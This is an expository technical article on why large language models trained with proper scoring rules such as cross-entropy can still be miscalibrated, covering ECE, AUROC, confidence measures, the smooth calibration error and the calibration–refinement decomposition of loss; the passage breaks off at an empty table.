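# Miscalibration in large language models trained with proper scoring rules, and why confident wrong answers survive temperature scaling

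## Confidence, calibration and proper scoring rules

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. A model with only this training is called a base model. Most models that the public uses have had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

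A model's probabilities matter to anyone deciding whether to act on its answers. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of a hundred answers and eighty of them are right, the model is calibrated, and a user can treat 0.8 as the chance that such an answer is right. If only sixty are right, the model is overconfident. Miscalibration includes both overconfidence and underconfidence.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace proper scoring rules to meteorology. In 1950, Glenn Brier looked for a way to score probability forecasts so that forecasters could not expect a better score by reporting probabilities they did not believe. Large language models are now trained with proper scoring rules.

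### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a language model produces one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them add up to one. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits count. Adding 5 to all three changes nothing, while a lead of one logit always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. (Dividing every logit by a common number, the temperature, shrinks or stretches those differences.)

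The formula turns any set of logits into numbers that look like probabilities, but training has to make them match how often things happen. Pretraining does this with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the toy case, the loss is 0.41 if the first token comes next and 2.41 if the third does. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the training text.

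### Why a forecaster should report 60%

Statisticians know cross-entropy as the log loss, and it belongs to a family called proper scoring rules. Suppose a forecaster believes that an outcome follows the distribution $Q$ but announces the distribution $P$. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the loss that the forecaster then expects. The rule is proper if

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

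so that no announcement beats the true belief. It is strictly proper if every other announcement does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy, better known for the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of the condition, in 1956. Part of the literature flips the sign and treats the score as a reward to maximise, which changes nothing of substance.

A small case shows what the condition buys. A forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.6 and has to announce a number $q$. Under the log loss the penalty is $-\ln q$ if it rains and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it stays dry, so the expected loss is

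$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q).$$

The slope of the expected log loss is $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = 0.6$. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for dry. Its expected value is $0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2 = 0.24 + (q-0.6)^2$, which is also lowest at $q = 0.6$. The last column of the table gives the expected rate of wrong calls, where the call is the outcome with the higher forecast probability and a tie counts as half a wrong call.

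| Announced chance of rain | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 | 0.250 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.330 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.392 | 0.40 |

When the chance of rain is 0.6, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.99 have the same expected accuracy, because both count as predicting rain and both are wrong four times in ten. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore class this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. An honest forecast gets the best expected score, but an exaggerated one can match it. Some natural-looking losses actually reward exaggeration. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the absolute error $|Y-q|$ as an example. For the rain forecaster, its expected value is $0.6 - 0.2q$,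 which is lowest at $q = 1$, so someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.6 does best by reporting certainty.

The log loss also penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. The Brier penalty for one forecast of rain cannot exceed 1, while the log penalty has no upper limit. If the day is dry, a forecast of 0.99 receives a log penalty of 4.6, and a forecast of 0.999999 receives 13.8.

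For a model that predicts tokens or classes from an input, the expected log loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) cite this as a standard result in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The result applies to the expectation over the true distribution, not to the average over a finite training set. Other losses also have this property, and *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) treats the whole family as possible training criteria for text generators.

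### Measuring calibration, and measuring something else

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as a condition on the predicted answer $\hat Y$, the true answer $Y$ and the confidence $\hat P$:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of answers, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. Plotted against each other, these give a reliability diagram. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and points below it mark overconfidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

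$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

with $n_m$ answers in bin $m$ and $N$ in all.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, with a probability of success for each. An audit found that 87 were well posed and still open. The model stated its probabilities in advance, so they are forecasts of success rather than judgments of finished answers.

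| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated | Share resolved | Gap | Conjectures × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 20.0 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 10.8 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 9.3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 3.6 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.9 |

The last column sums to 44.6, and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. The stated probabilities implied about 54 successes, but there were only 9. The ECE is probably higher than it would be on conjectures that someone else had picked, because selecting problems with high estimates tends to select overestimates.

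The stated probabilities are still informative, since the share of conjectures resolved rises from about 5% in the lowest band to 37.5% in the band from 0.80 to 0.89. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC here was 0.714, based on the 702 possible pairs of 9 successes and 78 failures. This estimate is rough because there were only nine successes, but the ranking would still have helped a mathematician allocate computing time. Conjectures with a stated probability of 0.75 or more were resolved 23.5% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the rest.

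A model can have a perfect ECE and a chance-level AUROC, or a perfect AUROC and a poor ECE. Suppose two models each answer the same ten questions and get seven right. Model A assigns 0.7 to every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Model B assigns 0.99 to its seven right answers and 0.95 to its three wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, and rejecting answers below 0.97 would remove every error. But its mean confidence is 0.978 against an accuracy of 0.7, which gives an ECE of 0.278 with ten equal bins. The Brier scores are 0.21 for A and 0.27 for B, so A does better on a proper score even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Recalibrating B would reverse that ranking, which is why statisticians split such losses into a part for calibration and a part for the rest.

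Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, also note that a model can push ECE towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy. They add that the estimate depends on how the analyst draws the bins. AUROC has the opposite weakness, since raising every confidence by the same amount does not change it.

### Four readings of confidence

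For an image classifier, confidence is the largest softmax probability. Researchers use at least four different measures of confidence for a language model that writes out an answer.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer tokens. This is easy to compute in a multiple-choice test. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) takes the probabilities of the letters A to D at the answer position, rescales them to sum to one and uses the largest as the confidence. When an answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of the token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66. Many researchers therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which in this case is 0.9.

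Another reading, which researchers call P(True), comes from showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is true or false. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) computes it as

$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

from the probabilities of the first token of the reply. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) skips the division and uses the probability of the "True" option as it stands, so even papers that share the name can report different quantities.

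The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works on any model, including those whose developers keep the token probabilities private, but Terranova and colleagues saw models favour multiples of five.

Finally, a researcher can ask the model the same question repeatedly, using random sampling, and count how often the most common answer appears. If it appears in seven out of ten responses, the confidence is 0.7. The researcher must first group free-text answers by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer.

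These four numbers can disagree because they describe different events. A token probability applies to one wording in one context, and a model may split its probability among several wordings of a fact that it reproduces reliably. Agreement among samples counts those wordings together. When the answer is a single letter and samples are drawn from the unmodified softmax, agreement is just a noisy estimate of the token probability. Because agreement measures only consistency, a model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it in ten samples out of ten. P(True) and stated percentages come from a further prediction, about what verdict or number tends to follow such an answer, and that prediction need not match the probabilities that produced the answer.

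The token probability of an answer can depend heavily on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, for five open instruction-tuned models on four question sets. The answers' mean token probability (the geometric mean over tokens) was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. ECE was almost the same in the two contexts, at 0.309 and 0.308, because the scores moved from mostly below the accuracy to above it. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The change in context also changed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Earlier studies disagreed about which of these two measures is better calibrated, and such differences in context may explain part of the disagreement.

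Stated confidence can also fail to distinguish correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Kim and Kang asked the models to rate their confidence in answers supplied to them. On average, the models rated the correct answer only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one, and they gave both the same rating in 46% of pairs.

No single way of measuring a model's confidence is best calibrated in every setting. Terranova and colleagues compared 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probability had the best calibration, followed by agreement among samples and then stated percentages. On a smaller check with open-ended questions, token probability had an ECE of 0.537, which was worse than the 0.490 for a score derived from the hedging words in the answer. A claim that a model "is overconfident" is therefore incomplete without the method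 used to measure confidence, and preferably the prompt.

### Confident and wrong

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of calibration beyond right and wrong answers and proposes four types of miscalibration, which can overlap. Probabilistic miscalibration occurs when a model's samples do not follow a distribution that the prompt specifies, as when a model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 answers 7 more than 60% of the time. Semantic miscalibration is a gap between confidence and factual correctness, and it includes confident false answers. Distributional miscalibration is a narrowing of the range of valid outputs, such as stories that all use the same clichés. Metacognitive miscalibration is a misjudgment of competence, as in the forecasts about open conjectures. Hu and colleagues offer the scheme as a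 diagnostic aid and do not claim that the four types have a common cause.

Recent models still give confident wrong answers, some more often than others. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) ran a small test with 102 chart-reading items per model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a mean confidence of 97.8% and got 84.3% right, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% and got 97.1% right, so stated confidence was no guide to which model was more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was also within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy at spotting fake portraits in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), where one model from a month earlier was overconfident by 29 points. But the related Sol Ultra was the model that was overconfident by 51 points on the conjectures. Calibration evidently depends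 on the task as much as on the model, and newer releases do not always improve it. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the worst Brier score belonged to one of Google's most recent models in the comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' public reports for nine recent model families and found no calibration results in any of them.

Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on two of every hundred answers it gives at 0.98 confidence. Gemini's error rate on the charts was about eight times that. Pretraining penalises such overconfidence at every token, and Hu and colleagues note that base models are often well calibrated. It is therefore unclear why models first trained with a loss that favours honest probabilities end up assigning near-certainty to so many false answers.

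## What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and on which premises

Cross-entropy is strictly proper, but training a model with it does not guarantee calibration. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular Python library, said that logistic regression, a simple two-class model, gives well-calibrated predictions because it directly optimises log loss, another name for cross-entropy. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) cites this claim and shows that it is false in general. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues more carefully that minimising cross-entropy fits a language model's probabilities to the frequencies in its training data, and that its confidence is well calibrated when those data represent the task. This argument also depends on premises other than representative data.

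### Six premises

1. The true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. Cross-entropy meets this condition strictly. With a loss that does not, such as the absolute error, training can reward exaggerated confidence.

2. The model family contains the true probabilities, or at least every simple remapping of the model's own outputs, and training finds the best member. A remapping is a rule that replaces each probability with another, such as "wherever the model gives 0.9, give 0.8 instead". Without this premise, the member with the lowest loss can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

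3. Loss on the training data stands for loss on new data. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, point out that a model's ECE on new data is at most its ECE on the training data plus the difference between the two. Their image classifiers had a training ECE near zero whatever the architecture, so the miscalibration on new images came almost entirely from the difference, which grew once a network fitted a small training set too closely.

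4. The data in use resemble the training data. Calibration belongs to a model and a population of questions together. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to all its answers on equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, and gets 90% of the history and 50% of the chemistry right. It is calibrated on the mixture, but a user who asks only about chemistry gets answers that are overconfident by 20 points.

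5. The event scored in training is the event the user cares about. Pretraining scores the next token of a text, whether or not the text is true. If a third of the passages on some topic repeat a myth, a perfect predictor of those passages gives the myth a probability of one third.

6. No later training stage used another objective. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher ratings or grades, need not reward honest probabilities, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) names it as a threat to the calibration that models have after pretraining.

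The fifth premise can fail even when the training text is accurate. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single token, so the event scored and the event of interest are nearly the same. A free-form answer can be worded in many ways, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, saw no reason to expect in advance that calibration on tokens would carry over to the meaning of whole answers. Nor does it carry over automatically to long texts. Cao (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared models' uncertainty over their own generated text with their log loss on human text. The two should match, but the gap between them grows as the text gets longer. Models with 70 billion parameters accumulated this error about as fast as models with half a billion.

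The sixth premise fails for most models the public uses. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports notably poor calibration in four open models tuned to human preferences. These models were chosen because they were poorly calibrated, so the result doesn't show how common poor calibration is.

If a premise fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but the model may still be calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of". If both sentences are equally common, the trigram model with the lowest loss gives "her mind" and "his mind" a probability of 0.5 each. It cannot represent the true probabilities, which are 0 and 1. It is wrong half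 the time, which matches the 0.5 it assigns, so it is perfectly calibrated.

### A proper loss whose minimum is miscalibrated

Logistic regression can fail where the trigram model succeeds. It computes a logit that is a straight-line function of the input and converts it into a probability:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ax+b)}}$$

Błasiok and colleagues consider inputs on a line, half of them from class 0 and half from class 1. Class 0 is spread evenly over the interval from −3 to 1, and class 1 over the interval from −1 to 3. Each class therefore has a density of 1/4 on its own interval. Left of −1 there is only class 0, and right of 1 there is only class 1. Between them, Bayes' rule gives class 1 a probability of

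$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14} = \frac12.$$

The true probability is thus a step function with values 0, 0.5 and 1, while logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve. By symmetry, the best curve has $b = 0$, and minimizing the expected log loss gives $a \approx 1.45$.

| Input | Share of cases | True probability of class 1 | Best logistic prediction |
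|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 25% | 0 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 1 | 0.81 to 0.99 |

Class 1 occurs half the time where this model predicts 0.75 and every time where it predicts 0.90. The model is therefore overconfident in the middle and underconfident at the edges, and the average gap between prediction and frequency is about 0.12. More data would not reduce this gap, because the calculation already uses the true distribution.

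The family includes a calibrated model. Setting $a$ and $b$ to zero gives a forecast of 0.5 everywhere, which matches the overall frequency of class 1. Its expected log loss is 0.693, while the best logistic curve achieves 0.424. Minimising the loss therefore selects the miscalibrated curve, because separating the classes reduces the loss by more than miscalibration increases it.

### Calibration as the absence of a profitable remapping

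The logistic model's predictions have a flaw that someone could correct without looking at the inputs again. Replacing every prediction below 0.19 with 0, every prediction above 0.81 with 1, and everything between with 0.5 gives the true staircase and lowers the expected log loss from 0.424 to 0.347. Logistic regression cannot produce this staircase because its logit must be linear in the input.

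Błasiok and colleagues turn this observation into a criterion. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability that the outcome $y$ is 1, let $\ell$ be any strictly proper loss, and let $\kappa$ be a remapping of probabilities. Then $f$ is perfectly calibrated exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad \text{for every } \kappa.$$

The proof treats each predicted value $v$ separately. If $f$ is calibrated, the outcome is 1 with frequency $v$ among all cases with prediction $v$. Because the loss is proper, no other number has a lower expected loss on those cases, so replacing $v$ with $\kappa(v)$ cannot lower it. Averaging over all values of $v$ gives the inequality. If $f$ is not calibrated, then for some predictions $v$, which together make up a positive share of cases, the outcome is 1 with a different frequency $r(v)$. Because the loss is strictly proper,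 remapping each such $v$ to $r(v)$ lowers the expected loss on those cases. The other cases are unchanged, so this remapping lowers the expected loss overall.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, credit Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra with first proving, in 1998, that remapping a calibrated predictor's outputs cannot reduce its expected loss. Based on the same idea, *V-ECE* (2026) measures calibration error as how much the best remapping would reduce a model's expected loss.

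This condition is much weaker than finding the true probabilities. It compares a model only with remapped versions of itself, which is why Błasiok and colleagues call it local optimality. The trigram model meets it. Decision trees should too, because they sort inputs into groups and give each group one probability, which training can change freely.

### Small gains and small errors

No real network is perfectly calibrated, and a network cannot be expected to compute every remapping, especially one that jumps abruptly from one value to another. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gentle remappings of the form $\kappa(v) = v + \eta(v)$, where the shift $\eta$ is 1-Lipschitz. This means that the shifts applied to two predictions never differ by more than the predictions themselves do. For the squared loss, they define the post-processing gap as the largest improvement that such a remapping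 can bring:

$$\text{pGap}(f) = \mathbb{E}[(y - f(x))^2] - \inf_{\kappa}\, \mathbb{E}[(y - \kappa(f(x)))^2].$$

The matching measure of miscalibration is the smooth calibration error, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced. It is the largest correlation between the model's errors and any gentle function of its predictions:

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta}\, \mathbb{E}[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))],$$

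where $\eta$ runs over the 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. It is zero exactly when the model is perfectly calibrated. The two quantities bound each other:

$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \le \text{pGap}(f) \le 2\,\text{smCE}(f).$$

Both sides follow from expanding a square. Shifting the predictions by $\eta$ changes the expected squared loss by

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\,\eta(f)] + \mathbb{E}[\eta(f)^2].$$

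The first term can reduce the loss by at most twice the smooth calibration error, and the second can only increase it, which gives the right-hand side. For the left-hand side, take a function $\eta$ whose correlation with the errors is $\beta$, and shift the predictions by $\beta\eta$. The first term becomes $-2\beta^2$ and the second is at most $\beta^2$, so the loss falls by at least $\beta^2$. (Cutting off any result below 0 or above 1 only lowers the loss further.)

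A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 0.7 chance of heads has a smooth calibration error of 0.2. Changing the forecast to 0.5 reduces the expected Brier score by 0.04, or $0.2^2$. The inequality also implies that if no gentle remapping of the forecasts reduces the expected Brier score by more than 0.01, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1.

The smooth calibration error can be much smaller than the ECE. Suppose half of all cases always turn out 0 and receive a forecast of 0.49, while the other half always turn out 1 and receive 0.51. The ECE, calculated separately for each forecast value, is 0.49. The smooth calibration error is only 0.0049, because moving both forecasts to 0.5, a change of 0.01, would make them perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and colleagues describe earlier work showing that the smooth error is always within a factor of two of the smallest average change in the predictions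 that could make them calibrated.

Because of that tolerance, a small smooth calibration error does not prove that the model's probabilities are as useful as they could be. In this example, a remapping that jumps, sending 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1, would eliminate the squared loss, while the best gentle remapping lowers it only from 0.240 to 0.230. Gopalan and colleagues construct cases in which the smooth error is arbitrarily small and an abrupt remapping still cuts a proper loss from 1 to 0.

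For cross-entropy, Błasiok and colleagues apply the remapping to the logits instead of the probabilities. The direct approach breaks down because the log loss has no upper limit. If a model predicts almost 0 and almost 1 where the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, its smooth calibration error is close to 0.05, but the possible improvement in log loss grows without bound as the predictions approach certainty. With logits, a gentle shift may move a prediction by at most 4, and a matching version of the smooth error then satisfies

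$$2\,\text{smCE}_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \text{pGap}_{\text{logit}} \le 4\,\text{smCE}_{\text{logit}}.$$

This version is never smaller than the ordinary smooth calibration error, so a small gap in cross-entropy guarantees that both are small. It also suits neural networks, because layers added to a classifier normally go before the softmax.

### Why large networks may leave nothing to gain

Unlike logistic regression, a deep network can use a few additional layers to compute a gentle remapping of its logits. If a network is noticeably miscalibrated, the inequality implies that some gentle remapping would noticeably reduce its loss on new data, and a slightly larger network could include that remapping. The inequality does not establish that training finds such improvements. Most of the heuristic reasoning concerns this step, for which Błasiok and colleagues offer three possible mechanisms.

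One premise is that the developers of a leading model would probably have added a layer and retrained already if doing so would clearly lower the test loss. This is plausible for a frontier model, but it assumes that retraining would find the improvement.

A second proof covers an idealised form of training that minimises the expected loss plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the model's complexity. It assumes that every gently remapped model is still in the family and that remapping raises the complexity by at most 1. A remapping that reduced the squared loss by more than $\lambda$ would therefore lower the total even after the added penalty, so the original model could not have been the minimum. The post-processing gap is thus at most $\lambda$, and the smooth calibration error at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Extending this result to real networks is conjecture, because it relies on the hypothesis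 that stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, behaves as if it applied such a penalty.

The remaining mechanism is a conjecture about gradient descent itself. In a deep enough network, remapping the output may take only an easy weight update, which training would have made before it ended. Błasiok and colleagues call this conjecture informal and speculative.

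*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger result about network size. For most values of $n$, the network with the lowest expected squared loss among all networks with $n$ nodes is approximately calibrated on every sufficiently large group of inputs that a smaller network with $k$ nodes could identify. In the earlier example, such a group might be the chemistry questions. If the network is biased on some group, $k+2$ more nodes are enough to detect the group and shift its predictions, which lowers the loss. But the lowest achievable loss starts at no more than 1 and never rises as networks grow, so it can fall by a large amount at only a limited number of sizes. For $k = 100$ and an error of at most 0.1, the theorem excludes no more than 10,200 values of $n$.

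The theorem assumes that training finds a network close to the best of its size, but it does not require any of these networks to represent the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues stress that they prove nothing about gradient descent or how much data it would need. They think training in a single pass over the data comes closest to their setting, because each example is then new to the model. Most large language models of the time were trained this way.

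Two papers from 2025 apply the idea to language models. In one, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration and local optimality remain equivalent when a model's possible outputs are sorted into any number of classes. They assume that pretraining reaches such a local optimum, and support this assumption with proofs of weaker statements and with experiments. The model must also be locally optimal on the particular questions a test uses, not just on average over the training text.

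Kalai and colleagues use a single adjustable factor. Take the set $A$ of all outputs whose probability exceeds some threshold, multiply those probabilities by $s$, and rescale everything so that the total is still one. If $p(A)$ is the share of $A$ in the training distribution and $\hat p(A)$ is the probability that the model gives it, the expected cross-entropy is

$$L(s) = -p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 - \hat p(A) + s\,\hat p(A)\bigr) + \text{constant}.$$

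Its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. A model that assigns a total probability of 0.8 to outputs whose true probability is 0.7 could therefore reduce its loss by scaling their probabilities down. At a local minimum the slope must be zero, if the model is flexible enough to rescale this way. The argument covers only one threshold, so its guarantee is much weaker than a low ECE.

Calibration of this sort does not prevent false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model has to make errors on arbitrary facts, which follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. But a calibrated model that has no information about someone's birthday would spread its probability over all 365 dates. Any date it generates has a token probability below 0.3% and is almost certainly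 wrong. These are low-confidence errors. A calibrated model's answers at 98% confidence are right about 98% of the time, so the pressure to guess about unknown facts cannot explain on its own why models are so often wrong when their confidence is high.

### A guarantee for L2-regularised training

The proof for penalised training uses the expected loss over the true distribution, which nobody can compute, and an abstract measure of complexity. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, replaced both with things that people use in practice. Their method minimises the average squared loss on $n$ training examples plus an L2 penalty, $\lambda$ times the squared size (norm) of the prediction function. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training examples, the result satisfies

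$$\text{smCE} \le \sqrt{\lambda + \text{err}} + 6R_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here err is the gap between the objective value that training reached and the lowest possible value. The first term bounds the smooth calibration error on the training data. $R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well functions in the family can fit random labels on $n$ examples. Together with the last term, it bounds how much larger the error can be on new data. The bound quantifies two of the premises, those about the model family and new data. Fujisawa and Futami prove a similar bound for cross-entropy.

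The theorem assumes two classes, independent examples from a single distribution, and functions of bounded size. It also assumes that gently remapping any function in the family gives another function in the family. This closure condition is hard to meet. Fujisawa and Futami examined it for kernel methods, which make predictions from a new input's similarity to each training example. The condition holds for the Laplace kernel, where similarity is $e^{-|x-x'|}$, only when the input is a single number. It fails for the widely used Gaussian kernel in any dimension. A weaker theorem covers the cases where the condition fails, but its bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

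The bound is loose even in the favourable case. With the one-dimensional Laplace kernel and perfect optimisation, a version that accounts for the penalty's effect on the size of the solution is approximately $\sqrt{\lambda} + 30/\sqrt{n\lambda}$. For a million examples, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives about 0.35, and reaching 0.1 would take more than 140 million examples. The formula is more useful for showing a trade-off, because a stronger penalty worsens calibration on the training data but makes it carry over better to new data. In experiments on synthetic data, the smooth calibration error of kernel ridge regression, the squared-loss method, first fell and then rose as the penalty increased. Kernel logistic regression followed the same pattern until the penalty became extreme. It then predicted the overall frequency of class 1 for every input, so its calibration error approached zero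 but its predictions carried no information about individual cases.

Fujisawa and Futami leave the extension to more than two classes for future work, so their theorem does not cover a language model that chooses among thousands of tokens. It is much better suited to the smaller task of correcting a trained model's confidence, where the input is one number per answer and the two possible outcomes are right and wrong.

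## Calibration error and refinement error

Calibration error is the part of a model's loss that could be removed by the best correction that takes only the model's confidence as input. Refinement error is the loss that would remain. In the ten-question comparison earlier, Model B gave its right answers a confidence of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.95. Changing 0.99 to 1 and 0.95 to 0 would lower its Brier score from 0.27 to zero, so its entire loss is calibration error. Model A gave every answer 0.7, which is already the best single value, so no such correction can lower its score of 0.21, and its entire loss is refinement error.

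### The terms and their formulas

Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $S$ be the model's confidence in it. Write $C = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]$ for the share of right answers among all answers with that confidence, which is the height of the reliability diagram at $S$. Finally, let $Q = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid X)$ be the probability that this particular answer is right, given everything in the input $X$. The expected loss is then a sum:

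| Term | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | $\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(C, S)]$ |
| Grouping loss | $\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(Q, C)]$ |
| Irreducible loss | $\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]$ | $\mathbb{E}[H(Q)]$ |
| Refinement error (grouping plus irreducible) | $\mathbb{E}[C(1-C)]$ | $\mathbb{E}[H(C)]$ |

Here $H(a) = -a\ln a - (1-a)\ln(1-a)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $a$, and

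$$\mathrm{KL}(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from announcing $b$ when the truth is $a$.

For the Brier score, we write the error as $S - Y = (S-C) + (C-Q) + (Q-Y)$ and square it. This gives three squares and three cross products, and each cross product averages to zero. Among answers with the same confidence, $S$ and $C$ are constant and $Q$ averages to $C$, so $(S-C)(C-Q)$ averages to zero. For any one input, $Y$ averages to $Q$, so the two products that contain $Q-Y$ also average to zero. The proof for cross-entropy works the same way, with ratios inside the logarithm instead of differences.

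*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) traces the split into calibration and refinement to the meteorologist Frederick Sanders, who introduced it for the Brier score in 1963. Jochen Bröcker extended it to proper scores in general in 2009, and Meelis Kull and Peter Flach added the grouping loss in 2015.

Refinement error can also be written as a baseline minus a reduction for telling cases apart. Under the Brier score, it equals $\bar{Y}(1-\bar{Y}) - \mathrm{Var}(C)$, where $\bar{Y}$ is the overall accuracy. A model that always reports its overall accuracy has $\mathrm{Var}(C) = 0$, so its refinement error equals the baseline, $\bar{Y}(1-\bar{Y})$.

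### A thousand answers at 0.9

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all with confidence 0.9, and 700 of them are right. Half the answers come from a group that is 95% right and half from a group that is 45% right. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) suggests questions about the capitals of US states and requests for academic citations in functional analysis as possible groups. Each right answer has a squared error of 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, so the Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$.

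| Term | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
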